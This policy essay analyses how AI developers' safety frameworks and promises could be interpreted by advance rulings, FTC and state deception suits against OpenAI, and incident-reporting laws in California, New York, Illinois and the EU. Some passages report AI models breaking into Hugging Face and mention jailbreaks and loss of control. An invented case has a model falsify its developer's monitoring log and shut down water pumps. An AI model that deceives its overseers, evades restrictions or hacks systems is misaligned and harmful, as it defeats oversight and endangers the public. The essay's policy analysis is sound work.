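American shareholders can propose resolutions for a company's annual meeting. An SEC rule lists the grounds on which the company may leave a proposal off the ballot, and companies used to ask SEC staff for a no-action letter before doing so.

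On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would stop answering almost all of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. They cited "current resource and timing considerations following the lengthy government shutdown", according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). The staff were still willing to answer requests made on one ground, but they received none.

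A company could still get a letter if it or its lawyers declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. The staff would reply, based solely on that declaration, that they didn't object. In August 2026, they ended both practices until further notice. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explains that the staff wanted to focus on reviewing companies' filings and that plenty of guidance already existed.

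An understaffed AI agency might be tempted to copy that season's letters. OpenAI would presumably have been happy to declare in February that it had a reasonable basis for its reading of the Preparedness Framework, and would then have had a government letter endorsing a judgment that no official had checked.

The IRS has changed course too, cutting back its rulings on common types of corporate reorganization by the early 1990s and fully resuming them only in 2024, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS renews corporate tax opportunities with letter rulings*. HHS OIG can't stop issuing opinions as easily because Congress created its procedure by statute, and requesters pay the cost of each opinion. A legislature could give an AI agency the same duty and funding source, but the agency would still need enough staff. Multinationals, for example, can agree in advance with tax authorities on the prices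 their subsidiaries charge each other. RegFollower reports that the median agreement in one understaffed program took 41.6 months in 2025, up from 33.5 the year before.

### What can AI developers ask now?

The EU comes closest to offering an answer. The AI Office talks to developers before release, so a developer could ask how the Office interprets "acceptable" risk. EU courts can hold an authority to precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, as long as the assurances don't contradict the law. A remark in an informal meeting would rarely be precise enough, so a developer would do better to ask for the answer in writing.

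The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, although the company remains liable for harm to others. The company can later use the authority's final report as evidence of compliance. A sandbox would help a company building, say, a hiring tool more than it would help OpenAI, because national authorities run most sandboxes and the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

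SB 53 doesn't provide a way to get an answer in advance, and California's attorney general writes formal legal opinions for public officials, not companies. He could still send a developer an advice letter. A letter might be legally safer than a general bulletin, since the California Supreme Court noted in *Tidewater* that agencies can give private parties advice letters without formal rulemaking. But it wouldn't bind a court, and probably wouldn't bind the next attorney general.

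A general New York law lets an agency issue a "declaratory ruling" on how a statute it enforces applies to particular facts. The ruling binds the agency unless a court sets it aside, and the agency can change it only for the future. The state's new AI office could presumably use this power for the disclosure statements it oversees. The office probably could not rule on whether a developer has broken its framework, because the attorney general enforces that part of the RAISE Act.

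### An invented request about GPT-5.3-Codex

This illustration assumes that California had an agency with power to give binding answers under SB 53, and that OpenAI wrote to it in January 2026. OpenAI could have asked two questions:

1. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. Does GPT-5.3-Codex need them if it lacks long-range autonomy?
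2. If not, is the attached evidence good enough to treat the model as lacking long-range autonomy?

| What the agency would need | Why |
|---|---|
| Earlier drafts of the disputed table, with notes on its purpose | To check whether OpenAI intended its reading before it had a model to release |
| Every test related to autonomy, including unclear results | TerminalBench is only a proxy, and the other evidence was mixed |
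| The score that would have counted as autonomy, and when OpenAI chose it | So that OpenAI couldn't set the bar after seeing the result |
| The model's planned internal uses, permissions and longest unsupervised task | The danger depends on what the model can reach |
| The best case for the opposite reading | OpenAI's lawyers know the weak points of their own argument |

Existing agencies would find the first question easier to answer. HHS OIG doesn't answer general questions of interpretation, but it could answer one tied to a particular model. The FTC ordinarily declines a request if an informed answer would take extensive testing, so it would probably decline the second question. HHS OIG can consult outside experts and pause its deadline while it waits for them. A California agency could similarly have consulted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was testing the model anyway.

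The agency might well have rejected OpenAI's reading, since the text probably favors the Midas Project's. OpenAI would then have had to add the safeguards or openly amend its framework. If the agency had accepted both the reading and the evidence, it could have attached conditions like these:

- OpenAI rewrites the table within 30 days to make clear that the safeguard depends on both capabilities.
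- Inside the company, a person reviews the model's work at least every eight hours.
- The answer covers only the tested version with the tools listed in the request.
- OpenAI reports within three days if the model gets around a restriction.
- The answer expires after 90 days.

An answer from early February would have expired in May. It would never have covered the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI would have had to ask again with newer evidence.

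### Secret answers and favored companies

If an agency answers companies privately, it can build a body of law that only those companies and their lawyers know. The five American procedures reduce this danger by publishing their answers. But the IRS and HHS OIG both let a requester withdraw before they issue an unfavorable answer, so the published answers probably make officials look more lenient than they are. A company that gets the answer it wanted also has no reason to appeal, so judges seldom get to correct a lenient reading.

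An AI agency could publish the question and its provisional answer even when a developer withdraws, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should also turn repeated answers into general rules. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended this to the SEC in 1970 for some of its no-action letters. Where a general rule wasn't feasible, ACUS suggested rules built around explained examples.

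Large companies may also benefit more from the procedure. The Tax Adviser notes that most spinoff rulings appear to go to bigger corporations, and the IRS has made more small businesses eligible for reduced fees, which RSM lists as $3,450 and $9,775. The fee hardly matters for frontier AI, since SB 53's main duties apply only to very large companies. The public is at a greater disadvantage, because HHS OIG's rules don't let a company ask about a business practice it has no part in. Under a similar rule, a watchdog like the Midas Project couldn't have asked about OpenAI's model.

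Australia's competition regulator can protect a company from legal action over a proposed agreement, but it first accepts written comments from outsiders on its draft decision. Parisi reports that the regulator generally has six months to decide, which is far too long for a model release. A two-week comment period on OpenAI's first question would have been manageable.

### Can the answer keep up with the model?

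An agency mostly learns the facts from the company that wants a favorable answer. HHS OIG requires a chief executive or comparable officer to certify that the information is true and complete. That discourages lying, but it doesn't help when the company itself doesn't know the facts. An AI agency would therefore need the right to run its own tests, much as the Justice Department does its own investigation before issuing a business review letter. The AI agency's answer should also list what nobody has tested and give no protection for it. Officials who have approved a release may be reluctant to find fault with it, so a different team should do any later checks.

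Speed is a harder problem. Even HHS OIG's 60 days would use up most of the time between OpenAI's releases. But OpenAI didn't need a model to ask the first question. It published its table in April 2025, ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex, and could have asked about the wording any time after SB 53 became law. For the second question, the agency and the developer could agree on the tests and the passing score while the model was still in training, so that only the results would be left to check. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without protection, because if silence counted as approval, an understaffed agency could end up approving everything.

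A model can also become more capable after release, when somebody gives it better software for planning or running commands. HHS OIG can end an opinion if new technology makes an arrangement riskier, but it doesn't look for such changes itself. An AI agency should require developers to retest their models and report any such changes. HHS OIG doesn't penalize a company that relied on an opinion in good faith if the company stops promptly when the opinion ends. That rule works for a model on a company's own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run it, can't withdraw every copy, so the agency should demand stronger evidence before it gives any answer.

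## What happens when courts and consumer-protection agencies decide afterwards?

No American agency gives developers a binding answer about their safety frameworks before release, so the first official interpretation will probably come from a judge after something has gone wrong. Federal law and every state's law prohibit deceptive business practices, so a company that tells the public its model is safe can face a claim even in a state that has never passed an AI law.

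### How a safety promise becomes a legal claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but doesn't define "deceptive". The FTC (1983) explained the word in a letter to a congressional committee. It finds deception when three things are true:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. Nobody has to have been fooled yet.
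2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve safety.

Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but the FTC (2016) was still applying the test three decades later. State tests are similar. Florida's courts ask whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

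The FTC holds a seller liable for a statement that reasonable consumers could read in two ways if one of those readings is false. Under that rule, OpenAI could have lost the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute even if its own reading of the table was reasonable, as long as the Midas Project's was too.

A plaintiff would first have to show that this law covers statements like the table. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised safeguards for its internal use of models, so that promise may not be material to consumers. OpenAI could also argue that a safety framework is a policy document and not advertising, but California courts may not accept that. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's letters and press releases defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, partly because Nike wanted to influence its customers. Nike later settled,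 so no court decided whether the statements were true.

One common defense for companies is that the statement was "puffery", an exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Whether this works depends on context. The FTC rejected it for a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because his other claims encouraged people to believe he meant it.

The other defense is that the statement was only an opinion. The FTC generally doesn't challenge opinions if consumers understand whose they are and how far to trust them. But it can act if the company didn't honestly hold the opinion, misrepresented the basis for it, or made it sound like a statement of fact.

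Since the 1970s, the FTC has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A developer that had not tested its safeguards could break the law by announcing that they would stop criminals, even if they turned out to work.

### Two sentences about the same model

Suppose outside experts attack a model's safeguards for 120 hours and find a universal jailbreak. The developer releases the model without fixing the problem. Its launch page could include either of these sentences:

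- "Outside experts attacked this model's safeguards for 200 hours."
- "This model has adequate safeguards against misuse."

| | "200 hours" | "Adequate safeguards" |
|---|---|---|
| What does it claim? | A fact, stated expressly | Perhaps only an opinion, but it may imply that the company knew of no serious hole |
| Would it mislead a reasonable consumer? | Yes, and the testers' records prove it | Only if consumers take it to imply something false, which may require a survey or expert testimony |
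| Is it material? | Presumed | Probably presumed, because it concerns safety |
| What is the best defense? | The company counted hours differently, for example by adding up several testers' time | The company honestly believed it, because it had other layers of protection |

The first sentence would be an easy case. The result for the second would probably depend on what else the company had said and what it knew. An email from its own safety team calling the safeguards inadequate would be stronger evidence against it than any dictionary definition. Disclosing the jailbreak deep in a system card might not help much, because the FTC doesn't assume that fine print corrects a misleading headline.

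### How "reasonable security" got its meaning

The FTC has dealt with similarly vague wording for more than 20 years. Companies often promise "reasonable" or "appropriate" protection for customers' data, and the FTC has no general regulation specifying what that requires.

The FTC began with companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email that showed all 669 subscribers to a Prozac reminder service one another's email addresses. Lilly had promised to protect their privacy, and in 2002 it settled the FTC's deception case. In 2005 the FTC brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer whose weak security had let thieves copy customers' card details. This time the FTC didn't rely on a broken promise and called the weak security itself unfair. Under section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers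 can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Almost every company settled with the FTC. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog argue that these settlements came to work like case law. The FTC published each complaint, which listed what the company had done wrong, such as keeping default passwords or storing card numbers unencrypted. Lawyers compared the lists and told their clients to avoid the practices on them. In 2015 the FTC published a guide with ten lessons from more than 50 cases.

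The comparison with case law is useful, but it makes FTC settlements seem better tested than they are. A judge hears both sides before deciding what "reasonable" means. In a settlement, the agency writes the complaint and the company agrees not to contest it, often because a trial would cost more. Other companies then follow the FTC's list even though nobody has checked whether it was right.

Hackers broke into the systems of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details for more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had used easily guessed passwords and left card numbers readable. Wyndham refused to settle at first and replied that it couldn't have known what the law required, since the FTC had never published a rule.

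In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected this defense. Wyndham had argued that courts owed the FTC's views no deference, so the judges asked only whether the company could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute. The statute calls for weighing costs and benefits, and the judges found that Wyndham should have realized it might fail that test, especially after the second break-in. They agreed that the earlier settlement orders gave little guidance on the law, but thought the FTC's complaints and its 2007 security guide would have given Wyndham some warning. Wyndham settled a few months later.

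An AI developer that did almost no testing would therefore have trouble defending itself on the grounds that nobody had defined "adequate". The defense would be stronger for a company that did 150 hours of careful testing and then learned in court that it should have done 200.

### The cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. One statement the state calls deceptive is that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". "Adequate" is Florida's summary, and the state's list doesn't quote OpenAI using the word. OpenAI could say that it never made the claim, and Florida would have to show that the company's many statements about caring for safety together amount to that claim.

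Florida's argument is stronger where it compares OpenAI's words with its conduct. It alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of testing to one week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also says the Preparedness Framework required evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. If the framework required this for GPT-4o, a court could use OpenAI's own standard to decide what "adequate" means. But OpenAI rated the model's risk "medium", so the lawyers may instead argue about what triggers a safeguard, as people did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

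The Florida Attorney General also claims that selling a product without adequate safety testing was unfair and negligent. Those claims don't depend on a promise, so Florida could win on them even if a court dismissed every statement about safety as puffery. Other developers might still learn very little from a negligence verdict, because juries usually don't explain how much testing would have been enough.

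In September, a federal judge sent the case back to the state court where Florida had filed it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). More than three months had passed, and the courts had decided only which of them would hear it.

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their separate lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages. These states too accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also cite models that hacked other companies. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children, and that a review of misaligned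 models had found nothing close to the July break-in.

California followed in November. Its attorney general accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Deception and public nuisance are much older legal theories than SB 53 and don't depend on it. Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

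The FTC is at an earlier stage. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of making a particular false statement, and it could close the investigation without publishing a view on what the companies' promises meant.

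On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They want the court to believe those warnings. The court may first have to decide whether the nonprofits can sue, since private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let an organization meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight the practice it was challenging.

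| Case | Safety statement at issue | Has a court interpreted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | ChatGPT is safe and goes through "adequate safety testing" | Apparently not; the federal ruling was about which court should hear the case |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Much the same | Apparently not |
| California v. OpenAI | Safety claims the state calls deceptive | Apparently not |
| FTC investigation | None made public | No case yet |
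| Public Citizen and others v. five developers | Leaders' warnings about the danger of AI | Apparently not |

### What could a judge order a developer to do?

On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled. Some of the eight states want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

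Like the promises, these requests use ambiguous terms. A judge who ordered "independent safety guardrails" would later have to decide what counts as a guardrail and who counts as independent.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because it was too vague to enforce. An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The court assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair, but found that the order didn't tell the company to do, or stop doing, anything in particular.

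To explain the problem, the judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program includes a particular measure, LabMD's expert would testify that it doesn't, and the order wouldn't mention the measure. A judge who sided with the FTC would be adding a new requirement to the order and punishing LabMD for having already broken it.

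The ruling doesn't bind Florida's state courts, but their own procedural rules support the same conclusion. An injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to another document. A judge therefore probably couldn't just order OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework. The order would have to set out the requirements, and the judge would first have to decide what the framework's table means.

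| An order likely to fail | An order a court could enforce |
|---|---|
| Maintain adequate safeguards. | Don't release a new model until outside experts have attacked its safeguards for 200 hours. |
| Stop misrepresenting the model's safety. | Don't publish a testing figure unless the testers' records support it. |
| Don't build self-improving models unless they are aligned. | Don't let a model change its own training code until a named person has approved the change in writing. |

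The orders on the right would go out of date. A judge is also badly placed to choose the 200 hours, so in practice the agency or the company would propose the number. After losing to LabMD, the FTC began writing specific measures into its data security settlements, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training, along with stricter outside assessments. An attorney general who wants an order about AI safeguards will need engineers to help draft it before the trial starts.

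Getting a specific order can be worth the effort, because it gives the FTC much more power than section 5 alone. The agency usually can't impose fines for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek large penalties from a company that violates an existing order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order.

### Safety claims made to investors

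Investors can also sue over a false safety claim. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Once such a filing takes effect, people who buy shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in it, generally without proving intent to deceive. The legal protection that established companies have for cautious predictions doesn't cover an initial public offering.

Some claims in such a filing are easy to check. According to Fortune, Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees may not directly hold company stock. If a trustee did directly hold stock, the breach would be clear without interpreting any ambiguous terms.

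A sentence like "we believe our safeguards are adequate" is harder to judge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out something important about how it formed the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but never asked a lawyer. A developer that called its safeguards adequate without testing them would be in a similar position. It wouldn't have to mention every employee who disagreed, since the Court thought a company could stay silent about one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved.

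After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued under securities law over the company's statements about its safety record, which included a specific injury rate. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, though. If a developer's weak safeguards let a criminal hurt thousands of people but the share price recovered within a week, investors would have little to claim. No court appears to have interpreted a safety statement in Anthropic's filing.

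### Does vague wording pay?

The SEC's case against SolarWinds suggests that vague wording often protects a company. The judge let the SEC pursue the company's concrete claims about passwords and access controls, but dismissed the part of the case about press releases, blog posts and podcasts. In those, SolarWinds had praised its own security in general terms, which he considered puffery. A lawyer who read that decision would advise an AI company to remove specific claims from its safety commitments and keep the general ones.

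The two sample sentences show how perverse the results can be. A developer that promised 200 hours of outside testing and managed 190 would have made a provably false statement, while a competitor that did no outside testing and called its safeguards "adequate" might escape liability. The FTC's requirement that companies have a reasonable basis for their claims reduces this problem, as do unfairness claims, which don't depend on what a company promised. But an unfairness case normally requires actual or likely injury, which is hard to prove for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

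Lawsuits also depend on who was hurt and who complained. The states have concentrated on teenagers, suicides and dangerous advice, and a judge could decide those cases without addressing misalignment safeguards. Even a case about those safeguards may settle before a ruling. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August ended a trial over teenage social media addiction. OpenAI could make a similar deal, and it would set no precedent for Anthropic or Google.

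Still, the losing party has to accept a court's answer, an advantage most of the other candidates lack. Courts can also force a company to hand over emails and test records that no outsider would otherwise see. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* describes attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers, but even a suit that is quick by legal standards can come years after the conduct at issue. Florida's complaint about the testing of GPT-4o came two years after the model's release in May 2024. LabMD's file had leaked by 2008, and the appeals court ruled in 2018, four years after the laboratory closed.

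| Test | Courts | FTC and state attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A judgment binds the parties, and an appeal ruling binds lower courts | Can investigate and sue; a settlement binds only those who sign it |
| Expertise | Mainly legal; depend on each side's experts | Experienced with advertising and data security, newer to frontier AI |
| Independence | Strong | Strong towards developers; most state attorneys general are elected, and President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 |
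| Open procedure | Public hearings and usually written reasons, though companies can keep some evidence sealed | Confidential investigations, then public complaints and settlements |
| Court review | Appeals | Yes, if the company fights the case |
| Speed | Usually years | Months to a complaint at best, often years to a result |

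## What happens when jurisdictions read the same commitment differently?

Courts in Florida and California could give the same OpenAI promise two different meanings, and neither would have to follow the other. Safety frameworks have the same problem because a developer usually publishes one for the whole world. From January 1, 2027, that framework has to meet requirements in California, New York and the EU, and Illinois adds its own a year later.

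Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if its safeguards "keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable", and tests then show that a new model is unusually good at deceiving voters. The developer could argue in all three states that its promise doesn't cover this, because the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation. But harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so a developer that signed the Code might have to hold the model back.

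### The legal texts side by side

The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three states also define a reportable incident the same way, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a much shorter deadline than California's law. The EU's terms, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe a broader set of harms and include no numbers.

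| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Catastrophic": a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same | "Systemic": a risk specific to the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale |
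| Reportable incident | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that injures or kills; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
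| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Whose reading counts | The courts', once the attorney general sues | The new state office's regulations, then the courts' | A state emergency agency runs the system; courts settle disputes | The AI Office's first, the Court of Justice's in the end |

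If a chatbot's bad medical advice leads to one death, a developer that signed the Code has ten days to report the death. The three states would probably not require a report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

The EU texts aren't fully consistent with each other either. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that harmed nobody. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The AI Office could clarify in guidance whether such breaches must be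 reported.

### One incident under four regimes

In this invented case, a model that is already on the market does maintenance work for a water company in Spain. It writes false entries in the log its developer uses to monitor it, then shuts down the pumps. A town has no running water for two days. Nobody is hurt, but repairs cost €40 million. The developer's engineers learn of the shutdown and find the false entries at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. They finish their investigation on March 11.

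| Regime | Does the incident count? | When is the first report due? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | March 16, or March 26 if "discovering" an incident means finishing the investigation |
| New York | Same words, same doubt | 9 a.m. on March 4, if the false entries already support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Same words, same doubt | The same time, to both the agency and the attorney general |
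| EU, under the Code | Almost certainly, at least as serious harm to property | March 3 for an irreversible disruption, March 6 for a cyberattack, March 16 for property damage alone |

The developer would probably tell the AI Office that the disruption wasn't "irreversible", since the water came back. It would also have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The states allow but don't require a developer to amend its first report. If the incident counts and a hospital had been about to run out of water, all three states would have required the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

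A developer reporting an incident to New York must state why it qualifies. If it does so on March 4, it will find it awkward to tell California on March 16 that the same incident doesn't meet the same definition. The New York Legislature also let the state's AI office pass reports to other governments, so the state with the shortest deadline may shape the interpretation in all three. Lawyers will try to prevent this by writing that the company is reporting only as a precaution.

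### What accountants mean by "probable"

Accountants have dealt with this kind of disagreement for decades. Both international and US standards require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is "probable". The international standard defines "probable" as more likely than not, or above 50%. The US standard defines it as "likely to occur" and gives no number, but accountants usually take that to mean roughly 70% or more.

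The two systems also measure the loss differently. Suppose a lawsuit would cost a company between $10 million and $30 million, with every amount in that range equally likely. The company would record the midpoint, $20 million, under international standards and the minimum, $10 million, under US standards.

| Chance of losing the lawsuit | Loss recorded under international standards | Loss recorded under US standards |
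|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | None |
| 60% | $20 million | None |
| 80% | $20 million | $10 million |

Where the company records nothing, it describes the lawsuit in a note. In the middle row, two honest companies with the same lawsuit and the same lawyers would report profits that differ by $20 million.

FASB and its international counterpart agreed in 2002 to make their standards compatible. In 2014 they published almost identical standards on revenue, which apply to a contract only if it is "probable" that the customer will pay. Each board kept its own meaning of "probable", so even their joint text has two thresholds. Projects on leases and bad loans ended with larger differences. In 2012 SEC staff finished a long study of whether American companies should switch to international standards. They did not recommend a switch, and those companies still use FASB's standards.

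The US and the EU found it easier to accept each other's financial accounts than to agree on a single set of accounting standards. In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies that use international standards to convert their results to US ones, and a year later the EU accepted US standards as equivalent to its own. Investors can work with both sets of standards because each company states which one it uses. An AI developer that calls its safeguards "adequate" could similarly state which definition it followed.

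### Copying the words

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to align it more closely with California's law. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline.

California's law, listed in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also directs the Department of Technology to align the definitions it recommends with federal ones where those fit the law's purposes.

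When states copy each other's definitions, companies have less work to do, but mistakes spread. It is doubtful whether the definition of an incident shared by California, New York and Illinois covers the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the models may not have deceived anyone. If California changes its definition to cover such cases, as Governor Newsom has suggested, it will no longer match the other two.

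Identical words can also acquire different meanings, as "probable" did. American states addressed this problem in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings. One clause requires judges to interpret the code with the aim of keeping the law uniform among the states. A similar clause in the AI laws would give a New York judge a reason to follow a sensible California ruling.

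### Accepting another regime's compliance

California, New York and Illinois each have a safe harbor for developers that follow a designated federal document, provided that document is substantially equivalent to the state's own rules or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal requirement also breaks the state law, so a state court could end up interpreting federal wording.

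In California and New York, the clause that lets developers comply through a designated federal document covers only incident reporting. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole act this way, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the federal document must also match the state's requirements on independent audits. None of the clauses lets a developer substitute a report made to another state or to the EU. Congress hasn't passed an AI incident-reporting law, so the states currently have little to designate.

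With mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, though each still decides which drugs to approve. They first agreed to this in 1998, but the arrangement stalled. A revised version took effect in 2017, and the FDA finished assessing every EU country's inspectors in 2019.

Regulators could do the same with AI tests. The AI Office could accept an American institute's finding that a jailbreak took ten hours and decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That would avoid repeating the most expensive work without requiring governments to agree on what "acceptable" means. But if governments also accepted each other's conclusions, a developer could get approval from the most lenient one and use it everywhere. As long as each government decides for itself, a company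 has to satisfy each one or leave that market.

### Will Congress override the states?

Congress can replace state laws with a national standard, set a minimum that states may exceed, or forbid state laws without replacing them. It tried the last option in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium but dropped it, according to CSIS. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's act, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

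The bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Someone would also have to decide what that phrase covers. A rule about testing before release clearly targets development, but a duty to report what a released model did to a water company may not. The deception lawsuits against OpenAI rest on general consumer law, so most would probably survive, and state courts would keep interpreting safety promises.

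Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. No bill that would override the state laws had passed by early December, and pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

### International pledges

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

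The shared alerts could help a government learn of incidents that don't have to be reported under its own law. But the Paris Call also adds "where appropriate" to the phrases that companies can interpret for themselves. The 2024 Seoul commitments, which 20 AI companies signed, also left phrases open to each company's interpretation. CSIS points to a scorecard on those commitments by the Midas Project, the group that challenged OpenAI in February. The scorecard graded only Anthropic relatively well, at B–, but companies don't have to accept the group's reading of the commitments.

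On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Given what happened with "probable", countries seem more likely to agree on a text by then than on what it means.

### Is the disagreement worth its cost?

Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to fill in four forms, so the usual complaint about the paperwork from several regimes isn't very convincing for them. But smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, and in an emergency the engineers who know what happened have more urgent work than explaining it four times. It is also unclear what anyone learns from having four sets of deadlines.

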